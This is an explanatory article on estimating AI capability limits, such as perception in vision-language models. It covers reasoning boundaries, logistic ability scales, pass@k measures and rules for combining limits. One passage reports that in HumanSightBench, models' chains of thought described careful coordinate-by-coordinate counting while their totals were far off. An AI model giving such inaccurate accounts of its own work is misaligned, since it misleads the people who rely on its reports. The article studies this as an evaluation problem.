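# Estimating the limits of abilities that cannot be scored directly, such as perception in multimodal language models

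## What a capability limit is and why some abilities cannot be scored alone

A capability limit is the hardest level of a task at which an AI model still reaches a stated accuracy. Evaluators can find some limits directly, for example by giving the model longer and longer multiplications until its accuracy falls below that level. Other abilities cannot be scored alone. The standard example is visual perception in vision-language models (language models that also take images as input). Perception here means recovering from an image the information a task needs. Any test of perception also tests whether the model can interpret the question, supply the facts it requires and draw a conclusion. Evaluators therefore have to estimate the limit of perception from scores that also depend on these other abilities.

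### One wrong answer, several causes

Suppose a bar chart shows invented figures for how much freight four countries moved by rail in a year: Austria 40 million tonnes, Hungary 30, Portugal 55 and Greece 25. The bars have no printed values, only an axis. A model is asked how much the landlocked countries moved in total, and the right answer is 70 million tonnes. The model must read the height of each bar against the axis and match each bar to its label. It must also recall that Austria and Hungary are landlocked, then select their values and add them.

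If the model answers 95, it may have thought Portugal was landlocked instead of Hungary and added 40 and 55. Or it may have known the geography but matched the 55 bar to Hungary's label. An answer of 35 looks more like a reasoning error, giving the average instead of the sum, though misreading both bars badly could also produce it. Even an answer of 70 doesn't prove that the model read the chart correctly, since it would also get 70 by reading Austria as 45 and Hungary as 25.

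Models sometimes answer a reasoning question correctly despite misreading the image, so a correct answer does not prove that the model read the image correctly. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025) took 150 diagrams from IQ-style tests and added to each reasoning question a second question about what the diagram shows. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the best reasoner among the models tested, got 41% of the reasoning questions right, and 29% of those correct answers came with a perception error. That is only about 18 diagrams, and the model is an old one.

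For charts, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *ChartProbe*, tried to pull the causes apart with simple questions that they generated from the code that draws each chart, so that the correct answer is always exact. Their "perception" questions ask for things visible without the axis or the labels, such as how many bars there are or which is tallest. "Grounding" questions ask the model to connect a label to its bar or to give a named bar's value. "Simple reasoning" questions ask for one operation, such as a sum or a ranking. In the wider sense of perception used here, the first two both belong to it. On bar charts three open-weight models scored as follows, in per cent:

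| Model | Perception | Grounding | Simple reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 36.8 | 52.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2 | 25.6 | 12.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 0.3 | 26.6 | 6.5 |

The separation is incomplete because a model must read two bars before it can add them, so a failed sum may still be a misreading. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained Qwen on perception questions alone, its simple-reasoning score on bar charts rose from 12.6% to 50.2%. Some of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format, but the original 12.6% is unlikely to have measured arithmetic. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also say that their method can identify the weak skill for a given model and type of image but cannot explain any particular wrong answer.

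The alternative is to have someone read the wrong answers and sort them by cause. *DataVista* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) about videos that present data in charts, does this for 120 errors by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It attributes 47.5% of them to perception, 42.5% to reasoning and 10% to misunderstood instructions. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a collection of elementary tasks, attributes 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. The two perception shares come from different models and different questions, and each depends on the test as well as the model. A test full of small print would produce a larger share of perception errors than one full of long deductions.

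### Ability, performance and the limit

A model's performance is its observed score on a given test, while its ability is the property that explains that score and predicts the next one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* with DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. We can't use that average to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even one that everyone agrees is very easy or very hard, because the average depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. Jo and Wilson (2025) conclude more generally in *Position* that a benchmark result is an inference about capability, and that this inference already assumes some theory of what being capable means.

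Failure does not prove that an ability is missing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point using the old distinction between competence and performance. *Just aware enough* (2026) reports a definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin that includes this distinction, under which a model has a capability if, under suitable conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Models can often succeed at a task occasionally but not reliably. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the top models solved 99.3% to 100% of the task families at least once in four attempts, but no model succeeded every time on more than 92.4% of them.

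Defining a capability limit also requires a measure of task difficulty and an accuracy threshold. Task difficulty is a feature that orders instances of the task from easy to hard, such as the number of digits in a multiplication. The accuracy threshold is the share of correct answers that the evaluator demands. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2024) call a capability limit in step-by-step reasoning a "reasoning boundary". In *Unlocking the Capabilities of Thought*, they found that GPT-3.5-Turbo multiplied with over 90% accuracy when the product was below about 220,000, but with under 10% accuracy when it was above 2 million. A limit means little without its threshold, because the same ability has a much higher limit at a 10% threshold than at 90%. Zhou and colleagues use a threshold of 50%.

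This recipe is harder to apply to perception, as the chart question shows. Suppose we measure difficulty by the number of bars and find that a model answers questions about the landlocked countries with 90% accuracy up to ten bars. More bars also mean more countries to classify and more numbers to add, so ten bars is the limit of all the abilities the task requires together. The limit of perception alone could be anywhere above ten.

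### From pixels to an answer

A vision-language model is roughly an image encoder attached to a language model. The encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. It then refines these lists by relating the patches to one another, as the overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. A further step converts the results into visual tokens, which have the same form the language model uses for words. A token is the unit of input that a language model processes, normally a word or a piece of one.

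Some detail can be lost when an image is converted to tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels. If the axis of the freight chart runs from 0 to 60 over 600 pixels, the difference between 40 and 45 million tonnes is 50 pixels, less than the side of one square. The numbers inside a token may or may not record where in the square the bar ends. Kanade and Ganu report that the models' internal representations become unstable for details near or below the size of a patch.

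In most current models, the visual tokens come before the question, and each token can draw only on those that precede it. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the visual tokens therefore contain only information from the image, whatever the question is. Using that information is a separate task for the later tokens.

Before answering, the model may write a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in words. For the freight chart, it might note that Austria and Hungary are landlocked, give their values as 40 and 30, and add them. If the model instead answers 95, a chain that gives Hungary's value as 55 helps an evaluator see where the error came from. However, little of such text is about perception. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that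 image descriptions made up 2.2% to 2.5% of the tokens in the worked solutions used to train its models.

A model's written account of examining an image is also not always a record of what it did. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models how many rings in a picture were exactly the same colour as a marked one. The correct number was 106. The models' chains of thought described careful counting by coordinates, but their totals ranged from 16 to 171. GPT-6 Astra gave 56, 78 and 121 on three runs.

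### Three obstacles to a separate score

An ability can be hard to score directly because nobody has agreed on a scale of difficulty for it. Multiplication problems can be ranked by their number of digits, but small objects, poor contrast, clutter and odd angles all make a photograph harder to interpret, and there is no accepted way to weigh these factors against each other. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes a way to grade AI systems on a range of human cognitive abilities, doesn't use a difficulty scale. It gives a system 2% of the total score for proficiency at one of five perception tasks, such as captioning an image, and 4% for proficiency at all five. The resulting grade doesn't show the level of difficulty at which perception starts to fail. Ranking tasks by how hard humans find them doesn't help much either. On the visual tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, the tasks that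 humans found harder tended to be easier for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

Some abilities are never used alone. For example, a plan for solving a word problem is of no use until someone does the calculation. This is a fairly mild obstacle to scoring planning, because a model can write its plan down. Chen and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo for plans and graded them by hand. Perception also affects scores on tests meant to measure other abilities. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) traces most errors on several abstract-reasoning tests to misread pictures. On one of these tests, perception accounted for 68.8% of the errors when LLaVA-1.5 interpreted the pictures and for none when GPT-4o did.

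The hardest obstacle is that no output shows the ability separately. Veikherman and colleagues give the example of a model that calls a red traffic light green. The encoder may have failed to register the red, or the visual tokens may have contained it and the language model failed to use it. Both failures produce the answer "green", so answers alone cannot show which one occurred. The difference matters in practice because the first failure calls for a better encoder and the second for changes to the language model. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found evidence of unused information on all four tasks it examined. On a task about artistic style, performance would have been 33.3% higher if the information already inside the model had reached its answer.

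All three obstacles apply to perception. Planning, by contrast, has a usable scale, the number of steps, and leaves a written trace. Chen and colleagues already treated it as measurable in 2024.

### What a better test can change

An ability is "unmeasurable" only relative to the tests available, and someone may build a better test. Kanade and Ganu noticed that four earlier collections of perception questions had no levels of difficulty, so they wrote programs that draw pictures with adjustable difficulty, using settings such as the number of letters, the contrast with the background, or the angle of a rotated shape. Human volunteers averaged 96.49% on the resulting test, and the best of eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 50.05%. However, the difficulty scale depends partly on one model, because Kanade and Ganu chose the range of settings by watching where GPT-4o began to fail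 often.

Wu and colleagues made perception scorable by having the model write out what it saw before solving anything. They used Sudoku grids and graph-colouring puzzles, for which a complete text version exists, so a program could compare the model's transcription with it. They concede that such a canonical description is hard to define for real-world images. Two people asked to write down everything relevant in a street photograph would produce different texts.

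With ordinary images, researchers have at best reduced the other demands. Su and colleagues collected 2,876 questions that need no specialist knowledge, keeping only those that three people answered correctly and that a model could not answer from the text alone. They also dropped questions that were too easy for current models, so the scores do not estimate everyday error rates. GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three attempts. It scored 27.5% on counting objects. Both scores are low for tasks that people find easy, but Su and colleagues say that their filters do not isolate perception as the cause of an error. Errors can also come from a misinterpreted question, faulty reasoning or a mistake by the model that marks the answers.

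Researchers can now measure perception of generated shapes and puzzle grids, but mostly not of photographs. Charts fall in between because the code behind a chart provides exact answers, but real questions about the chart still require knowledge and reasoning.

### Five responses

This framing of the problem comes from Chen, Qin and colleagues' *RBF++* (May 2025). Their 2024 framework covered abilities with an obvious measure of difficulty, such as arithmetic and planning. *RBF++* addresses capabilities it calls "unmeasurable" and gives multimodal perception and knowledge across many domains as examples.

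It proposes two ways to handle an unmeasured limit. The first replaces the limit with a single fixed number for a given set of tasks, inputs and prompts. The second splits the limit into domain knowledge and perception, so that evaluators can measure domain knowledge and infer something about perception.

Wu and colleagues responded differently, by giving the model a correct text description of the image so that any remaining errors had to come from reasoning. Latent-variable models, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) traces to psychological testing, treat ability as a hidden quantity and infer it from the pattern of successes and failures across items of varying difficulty. Veikherman and colleagues report a range. Under their assumptions, at least 77.5% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors about the colour, material or shape of objects were failures to use information that the model had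 already encoded.

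## Measuring one ability's limit on a scale of difficulty

Chen and colleagues' two methods for estimating an unmeasured limit both start from limits that evaluators can measure, such as those of calculation and planning. Even these limits have several definitions, and which of two models is better can depend on the definition.

In 2024 Chen and colleagues defined a model's reasoning boundary on a task, at an accuracy threshold K, as

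B(K) = sup { d : Acc(d) = K }

Here d is the difficulty of a problem, Acc(d) is the model's accuracy at that difficulty, and sup (supremum) is roughly the largest value in the set. If accuracy falls steadily as products get larger, B(90%) is the product size at which accuracy drops to 90%.

The formula can fail to give a boundary when difficulty comes in whole steps, because it requires accuracy to equal exactly 90%. Suppose a model solves 95% of two-step problems and 84% of three-step problems. Its accuracy is never exactly 90%, so the formula gives no boundary, although two steps is the obvious answer.

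In *RBF++*, Chen and colleagues changed the formula to

B(K) = sup { d : Acc(d) ≤ K }

This is worse. If accuracy falls with difficulty, the problems on which the model scores 90% or less are all the hard ones, from three steps upwards without end. Every model would have an infinite boundary, however weak it was. The sign is almost certainly a slip, because the accompanying text describes the boundary as the greatest difficulty at which accuracy "exceeds" the threshold. The formula that matches this description, counting a score exactly at the threshold as a pass, is

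B(K) = sup { d : Acc(d) ≥ K }

This method gives a boundary of two steps in the example, but it still relies on accuracy falling as difficulty rises. A model that scores 95%, 85% and 92% on problems of one, two and three steps would get a boundary of three steps, despite missing the threshold at two. A cautious evaluator could stop at the first level the model fails. Such caution matters for perception, where tasks that humans find harder are sometimes easier for models.

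### Three regions and a binary search

Chen and colleagues divide problems into three regions by the model's accuracy on them. Problems above 90% accuracy are "completely feasible", those below 10% are "completely infeasible", and those in between are "partially feasible". Confusingly, they use "reasoning boundary" for both the regions and their edges.

Voting, in which the model writes several chains of thought and the most common answer wins, affects the regions differently. It raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in the middle region but did nothing in the infeasible region, where accuracy was about 9.5%. This is roughly what we should expect, because a correct answer that turns up 40% of the time will usually win if the errors are scattered, while one that turns up 5% of the time will lose if the model often repeats the same mistake. The result doesn't show that the threshold should be 10%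 rather than, say, 15%, so the two thresholds are best treated as conventions.

Chen and colleagues locate a boundary with a binary search, which roughly halves the range of possible answers with each test. Suppose difficulty runs from one to sixteen steps and the threshold is 90%. The evaluator starts with eight-step problems. The model scores 40%, so the boundary must be lower. The model then scores 85% on four-step problems, which is still too low, 97% on two-step problems, and 91% on three-step problems. The boundary is therefore three steps, and the evaluator found it in four tests instead of sixteen.

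Each test needs plenty of problems. With only 20 problems, a model whose true accuracy at some level is 85% has about a 40% chance of getting at least 18 right and passing the 90% threshold by luck. The search never retests a level, so an early error carries through to the final estimate.

What the search looks for is also somewhat ambiguous. Chen and colleagues describe a boundary such that accuracy on all problems below it approaches 90%. Taken literally, that is the average accuracy on the easier problems, not the accuracy at the boundary. If a model scores 100%, 98%, 90%, 80% and 60% at levels one to five, with equally many problems at each, its accuracy at each level stays at or above 90% up to level three, but its running average stays above 90% up to level four. The literal reading can't work for the 10% boundary, because success on easy problems would keep the average far above 10%.

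### From GPT-3.5-Turbo to reasoning models

The original measurements are now of historical interest. GPT-3.5-Turbo's two boundaries for multiplication, at products of about 220,000 and 2 million, are only one digit apart. Its limit for addition and subtraction was far higher, at around 10^15. In planning, its accuracy exceeded 90% only on one-step problems and fell below 10% beyond four steps. Human graders judged each plan regardless of whether the final answer was right. Plans written as computer code were more accurate than plans in ordinary language.

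Chen and colleagues built BigGSM, a set of 610 mathematical word problems that need both planning and calculation. The problems have between 1 and 16 steps, with an average of about 38 problems for each number of steps and fewer for any particular size of calculation. GPT-4 drafted templates for the problems, people corrected them, and three experts checked the finished versions.

Among the more than two dozen models tested, every open-weight model had a 90% boundary of zero, so that boundary could not distinguish the smallest open model from the largest. But the 10% boundary rose with the number of parameters.

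In 2025 Chen and colleagues added BigGSM++, an expanded version for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They found that reinforcement learning (here, training that rewards a model for good answers) raised one boundary by a factor of about 100, but it isn't immediately clear which one. In the introduction they place the gain at 10% accuracy and add that the 90% boundary hardly moved. Their section on reasoning models is confusing. They start a sentence with the 90% region, mention a minor improvement compared with the 10% region, and then give the factor of nearly 100 over DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1. In the next sentence they stress the effect of reinforcement learning on the 90% region.

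The gain most likely belongs to the 10% boundary. The introduction is unambiguous, and the tangled sentence makes sense if the factor of 100 refers to the 10% region mentioned just before it. The next sentence closely resembles one in the 2024 paper about OpenAI's o1, whose 90% boundary was almost three times that of other models, so it may be left over from that paper. However, Chen and colleagues also report that R1 improved at both thresholds in a fairly balanced way, while OpenAI's o3-mini improved mainly at 10%, so "hardly moved" may be too strong for R1.

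Neither passage specifies which measure of difficulty the factor of 100 applies to. If the boundary is the size of the product in a multiplication problem, a hundredfold gain would add two digits, but if it is the number of steps in a plan, the same gain would raise a four-step limit to 400 steps.

### The level at which a model succeeds half the time

In *General Scales*, Zhou and colleagues use the scores at every level of difficulty instead of searching for one crossing point. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. The ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, and follow a written description of each level. On most of the knowledge scales, level 3 corresponds to high school and level 5 to graduate study.

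They then tested 15 models and fitted a logistic curve to each model's results on each scale:

P(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(d − θ)))

P(d) is the chance of success at level d, and a sets how steeply the curve falls. At d = θ the chance is 50%, and Zhou and colleagues call this level the model's ability. Llama-3.1-405B, an open-weight model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. It should therefore correctly answer about half the questions at level 4.3, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5.

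The mix of questions affects an ability score much less than it affects an average score. Llama's average on the natural-science questions was 62%. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability score at 4.3.

Strictly, Zhou and colleagues define ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, according to the supplement to the version published in *Nature* in 2026. This area is nearly equal to θ for a strong model, but the two can differ noticeably for a weak one. With a = 1, a θ of 4.3 gives an area of 4.31, while a θ of 1 gives an area of 1.31 because the curve is already down to 73% at level 0.

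Most questions place several demands on a model at once, which is also why perception is hard to score. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues therefore keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher. This left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for natural-science knowledge.

This reduces the mixing but doesn't remove it. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives the example of a question at level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. A model with abilities of 6 and 1 on those scales will probably fail for lack of natural science. But the filter removes the question from the natural science scale, so the failure will count against the model's formal science instead.

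The same analysis uses Zhou and colleagues' scores for 21 models. On every scale, at least one model scores above level 5. No question is rated above 5, so these higher scores are extrapolated from how reliably the models answer questions well below their limits. The fit also depends on the assumption that accuracy drops to zero at level 20, far above the rating of any question in the set.

All of this work is text only, in the 2026 version as in the first. None of the 18 scales measures seeing.

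### How the threshold can change the order of two models

On a logistic curve, the 90% limit lies 2.2/a levels below θ and the 10% limit lies 2.2/a levels above it, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. In an invented example, model A has θ = 4 and a steep curve (a = 2), while model B has θ = 4.5 and a shallower one (a = 1).

| Threshold | Limit of model A | Limit of model B |
|---|---|---|
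| 90% | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 6.7 |

Model A has the higher limit at 90%, and model B has the higher limit at the other two levels. A is the better choice for someone who needs dependable answers, but someone who can check answers and discard the bad ones may prefer B, because it sometimes solves problems that A almost never solves.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini seem to be a real example of such a pair. Chen and colleagues report that R1 did better on MATH, a benchmark of medium difficulty, and that o3-mini matched or beat R1 on the harder AIME competition problems. They link this to o3-mini's gains at the 10% boundary. Because these are scores on two whole benchmarks, they support the explanation but don't test it directly.

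When a grader gives partial credit, a benchmark may also need a threshold to decide which answers count as correct. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts a task as passed when its score reaches 0.75. Moving that threshold to 0.70 or 0.80 left the ranking of models much the same, with Kendall correlations of 0.89 and 0.93. Moving it to 0.90 lowered the correlation to 0.74, so roughly one in eight pairs of models switched order.

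### One success in k tries, or k successes

So far each question has had one try, but models often give different answers when asked again. Evaluators therefore use two further measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

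For a task with a 70% chance of success on each try, *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives about a 97% chance that at least one of three tries succeeds (pass@3) and a 34.3% chance that all three do (pass^3). It recommends pass@k where a person can pick the best of several outputs, and pass^k for agents that work without supervision. Either can replace single-try accuracy in the definition of a limit.

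In practice p is unknown, and the evaluator has only c successes in n tries. The usual estimates, which *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) and several other recent studies use at least in part, come from counting the possible groups of k tries:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. Suppose a model succeeds on two of four tries, and k is 2. The four tries form six pairs. One pair contains only failures, so pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. One pair contains only successes, so pass^2 is 1/6, or 17%. With the observed rate of 50%, the simpler formulas would give 75% and 25%. Those estimates are biased because, over many repetitions, they average too low for pass@k and too high for pass^k.

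An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single case. *AgentWorld* (2026) takes an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, calculates a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or about 17%, but ten trials are too few to estimate it reliably.

The same caution applies at the bottom of the scale. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that when a model has no observed successes, its estimated pass@k is zero for every k, but its true probability of success may not be. For example, a model that succeeds 7% of the time will fail ten times in a row almost half the time.

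### How the number of tries can change the order

Extra tries can't change which model does better on a single question, because both measures rise with p. They can change which does better over a set of questions, because two models with similar averages may spread their successes differently. For example, a steady model might solve some questions every time and the rest never, while an erratic model has the same chance on every question at a given level. The table shows the percentage of questions each model solves. The steady model's figures are the same for any number of tries.

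| Level | Steady model | Erratic model, one try | Erratic model, pass@3 | Erratic model, pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 86 |
| 2 | 90 | 80 | 99 | 51 |
| 3 | 70 | 60 | 94 | 22 |
| 4 | 50 | 40 | 78 | 6 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 | 58 | 2 |

At a threshold of 50%, the steady model's limit is level 4 under all three scoring rules. The erratic model's limit is level 3 with one try, level 5 if at least one of three tries must succeed (pass@3), and level 2 if all three must succeed. The erratic model has the higher limit by pass@3 even though it is worse than the steady model at every level on a single try.

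Researchers have argued about a real version of this since 2025, when several groups reported that models trained with reinforcement learning beat their base models when each had one try but lost to them when each had hundreds. Some took this as evidence that the training only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. In this debate, "reasoning boundary" usually means what a model can solve at least once in many tries, which differs from Chen and colleagues' definition. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found this reversal on AIME problems for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for a 32-billion-parameter one. It advises caution because pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k tries, is sensitive to the settings used to generate answers.

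Many of the reported crossings may be noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine publicly available trained models under the usual limits on answer length and found no crossing that survived correction for multiple comparisons. When Yang allowed longer answers and used 1,060 new competition problems, two small models did show one. One of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, was reliably ahead of its base model for up to 10 tries and reliably behind from 61 tries to 128, the most Yang allowed on these problems. Two larger models showed no reliable loss.

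Yang traces the losses at high k to the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve but on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer, much like the steady model in the table. Before ProRL-1.5B, another of the small models, was trained, its base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 tries. After training, ProRL solved one of them in 105 of 128 tries and the other in none.

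The limit on answer length can also change the result. On a separate set of 1,000 problems, Yang found no crossing for DeepScaleR with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an apparent but statistically unsupported one at 16,000, and a supported one at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, the base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its answers and DeepScaleR on 12.2%. An answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong.

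## Combining several limits into one

Solving a BigGSM problem requires both a plan and correct arithmetic. Evaluators who know a model's separate limits for planning and calculation still don't know its limit for doing both at once, so they need a rule for combining the separate limits into a joint one. They may also need to use the rule in reverse, to work out a limit they can't measure directly, such as that of perception, from the joint limit and the limits they can measure.

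Chen and colleagues propose what they call the combination law:

1/B = 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + … + 1/Bₙ

B is the joint limit, and B₁ to Bₙ are the normalised limits, which are the measured limits rescaled to a common scale. If the normalised limits are 6 and 12, then 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4, so the joint limit is 4. The joint limit is always lower than the lowest normalised limit.

### Deriving the law

*RBF++* derives the law from two premises about how difficult a task is for a given model. The first is that difficulties add. If planning a problem has a difficulty of 2 for the model and calculating it has a difficulty of 3, solving the whole problem has a difficulty of 5. The second is that a limit is the reciprocal of difficulty, so doubling the difficulty halves the limit. The total difficulty, 1/B, is therefore the sum of the separate difficulties, which gives 1/B = 1/B₁ + 1/B₂ + ⋯.

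Chen and colleagues present both premises as definitions, but they have already defined a limit by the model's accuracy. Whether limits defined this way behave like reciprocals of quantities that add together is an empirical question.

They would behave this way if the parts shared one limited capacity. Suppose that on a problem at level d, planning uses d/6 of this capacity and calculation uses d/12, and the model fails once the total exceeds 1. Since d/6 + d/12 = d/4, the model can manage up to level 4. If planning and calculation had separate capacities, it could manage up to level 6, where planning would reach its limit.

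A third premise is that the parts are independent, meaning that better planning does not change the calculation limit and that doing both together adds no extra difficulty. Chen and colleagues (2024) say they leave aside more complex relationships among the limits, such as causal ones.

The last step deals with the fact that nobody measures difficulty directly. Chen and colleagues take each measured limit M, subtract a constant b, and treat difficulty as an unknown smooth function of the reciprocal, x = 1/(M − b). A Taylor expansion writes such a function, near a chosen point, as a constant plus a term in x, a term in x² and so on. They keep only the linear term, whose slope is N, and drop the constant because it was typically zero in their experiments. This gives the working version of the law:

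1/B ≈ N₁/(M₁ − b₁) + N₂/(M₂ − b₂) + … + Nₙ/(Mₙ − bₙ)

Each normalised limit is therefore (M − b)/N.

Dropping the higher terms is safe only near the chosen point. Suppose the true difficulty is x², b is zero, and the expansion is around a limit of 10 steps, where x = 0.1. For a weaker model with a limit of 5 steps, x is 0.2 and the true difficulty is 0.04, but the linear version gives 0.03. Constants that are accurate for one model may therefore be inaccurate for a much weaker or stronger one.

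The 2024 version of the law multiplies the whole sum by (n − 1), where n is the number of parts. The factor comes from a different argument about what happens when one limit becomes infinite. That argument has a gap, because it adds limits and then adds their reciprocals as if the second step followed from the first. With two parts the factor is 1, so it makes no difference. With three normalised limits of 6, the 2024 version gives a joint limit of 1 and the 2025 version gives 2. If the third limit then becomes infinite, only two limits of 6 remain and the joint limit should be 3. The 2025 version gives 3, but the 2024 version gives 1.5.

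A different choice of N can absorb the factor as long as the number of parts stays the same. The factor would cause problems when that number changes, as it does when *RBF++* later splits one limit into two, so dropping it was an improvement.

### Adding steps to products

The planning limit is measured in steps and the calculation limit by the size of a product. The constant N removes these units. Suppose b is zero and a model has a planning limit of 4 steps, with N equal to 2 steps, and a calculation limit of 200,000, with N equal to 50,000. The normalised limits are then 2 and 4, and the joint limit is about 1.33. The scale for this joint limit is specific to this pair of abilities, this task and this style of prompt, so a joint limit of 1.33 on BigGSM cannot be compared with one of 1.33 on another benchmark.

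Chen and colleagues estimate N and b from a development set (questions set aside for tuning), or from 20% of the test questions if there is no development set. For BigGSM, that would be 122 problems.

N and b can correct for a change of units, such as from miles to kilometres, but not for a different choice of scale. Suppose b is zero and a model's multiplication limit rises from 220,000 to 2.2 million. If we measure difficulty by the size of the product, the calculation term in the law shrinks by 90%. If we measure it in digits, the limit rises from 6 to 7 and the term shrinks by only 14%. Both scales are reasonable, but the law can't hold exactly on both. This is a serious problem for perception, which has no agreed scale.

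### How Chen and colleagues tested it

The first test used arithmetic expressions such as (1 + 2) × 3 − 4. GPT-3.5-Turbo's limit for addition was so high that it hardly mattered, so the two limits to combine were those for multiplication and for planning the order of operations. On BigGSM, the two limits were those for planning the steps and for calculating each one.

The third test used HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require the model to link several facts. The task had two parts, planning the "hops" from fact to fact and having the knowledge needed for each hop. Chen and colleagues had no direct measure of how hard a piece of knowledge is, so they estimated it by counting the entities in each hop with a program that recognises names.

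They judged by eye whether the law matched the model's accuracy. They plotted the accuracy, drew the law's boundaries for 90% and 10%, and described the match in terms such as "completely consistent" and "fully aligns". They did not measure how well the curves fit or report a comparison with any other rule. In a checklist attached to the 2024 paper, they called the law "more of an empirical formula".

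At a given threshold, a model has one planning limit and one calculation limit, so the law yields a single number, and it isn't obvious how it produces a boundary curve. To draw a curve through a plot of problems, Chen and colleagues presumably replaced the model's limits with each problem's own number of steps and size of product. Such a curve flattens out, so below a certain number of steps, a problem would count as within the limit however large its products were, which can't be right. A suitable b can hide this by moving the flat part below one step. Adjusting the two Ns and two bs also lets a smooth curve follow many different boundaries.

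The most informative problems would be those that bring both planning and calculation close to their separate limits. The model should fail on these problems if the two parts draw on the same limited capacity, and usually succeed if each has its own. Counting right and wrong predictions on these problems would be more useful than plotting the whole range.

### When a tool removes one limit

If a model can use a calculator for its arithmetic, its calculation limit becomes practically infinite. The calculation term in the law drops to zero, and the joint limit equals the normalised planning limit. On BigGSM, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 57.0% with ordinary chain of thought, 71.6% with tools, and 78.3% when it wrote its reasoning as a program for a computer to run. Chen and colleagues attribute the highest score to code expressing a plan more clearly. These scores are from 2024 and an old model, and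 are included only as a test of the law.

Experiments that remove one obstacle are weak tests of how limits combine, because almost any rule predicts that removing an obstacle helps. If the weaker ability alone sets the limit, a calculator helps whenever calculation is the weaker one. If success rates multiply, the 71.6% score with a calculator is the success rate for planning, and the 57.0% score without one implies a success rate for calculation of 57.0/71.6, or about 80%. The result does count against a rule under which enough skill in one ability makes up for any weakness in another, because the calculator should then have brought the score close to 100%.

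Chen and colleagues also use the law to advise on prompting. More steps make each calculation smaller but the plan longer, so an intermediate number of steps should work best. They wrote a prompt that asks for as few steps as possible, with at most five operations per step and no product above 150,000. It raised accuracy from 57.0% to 64.4%. Again, any rule in which long plans and large calculations both reduce accuracy would lead to the same advice.

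### Three other rules

The simplest alternative is the weakest link:

B = min(B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ)

A model that can plan up to level 6 and calculate up to level 12 can then solve problems only up to level 6, and extra calculating ability does not raise that limit.

The product rule works with success rates instead of limits:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If a model reads a chart correctly 90% of the time and then reasons correctly 80% of the time, it should answer 72% of questions correctly. This multiplication rule is true by definition when every stage is necessary and p₂ is the chance of success at the second stage given success at the first. It becomes an assumption when evaluators test each stage alone and multiply the results. According to *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026), this requires that the model be as likely to solve each part inside the combined task as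 on its own, and that success on one part be independent of success on the other.

Even then, the product is correct only for a single try. Suppose a model solves each of two parts half the time. With two tries at each part separately, it has a 75% chance of solving each one at least once and a 56% chance of solving both. But with two tries at the combined task, it has only a 44% chance of succeeding, because it has to get both parts right in the same try.

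In a compensatory rule, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another. A standard version, which *A LASSO-Based Method for Detecting Item-Trait Patterns of Replenished Items* credits to the psychometrician Reckase, is a weighted sum inside a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + c))

The θs are the abilities, the as are their weights for a given question, and c is higher for easier questions.

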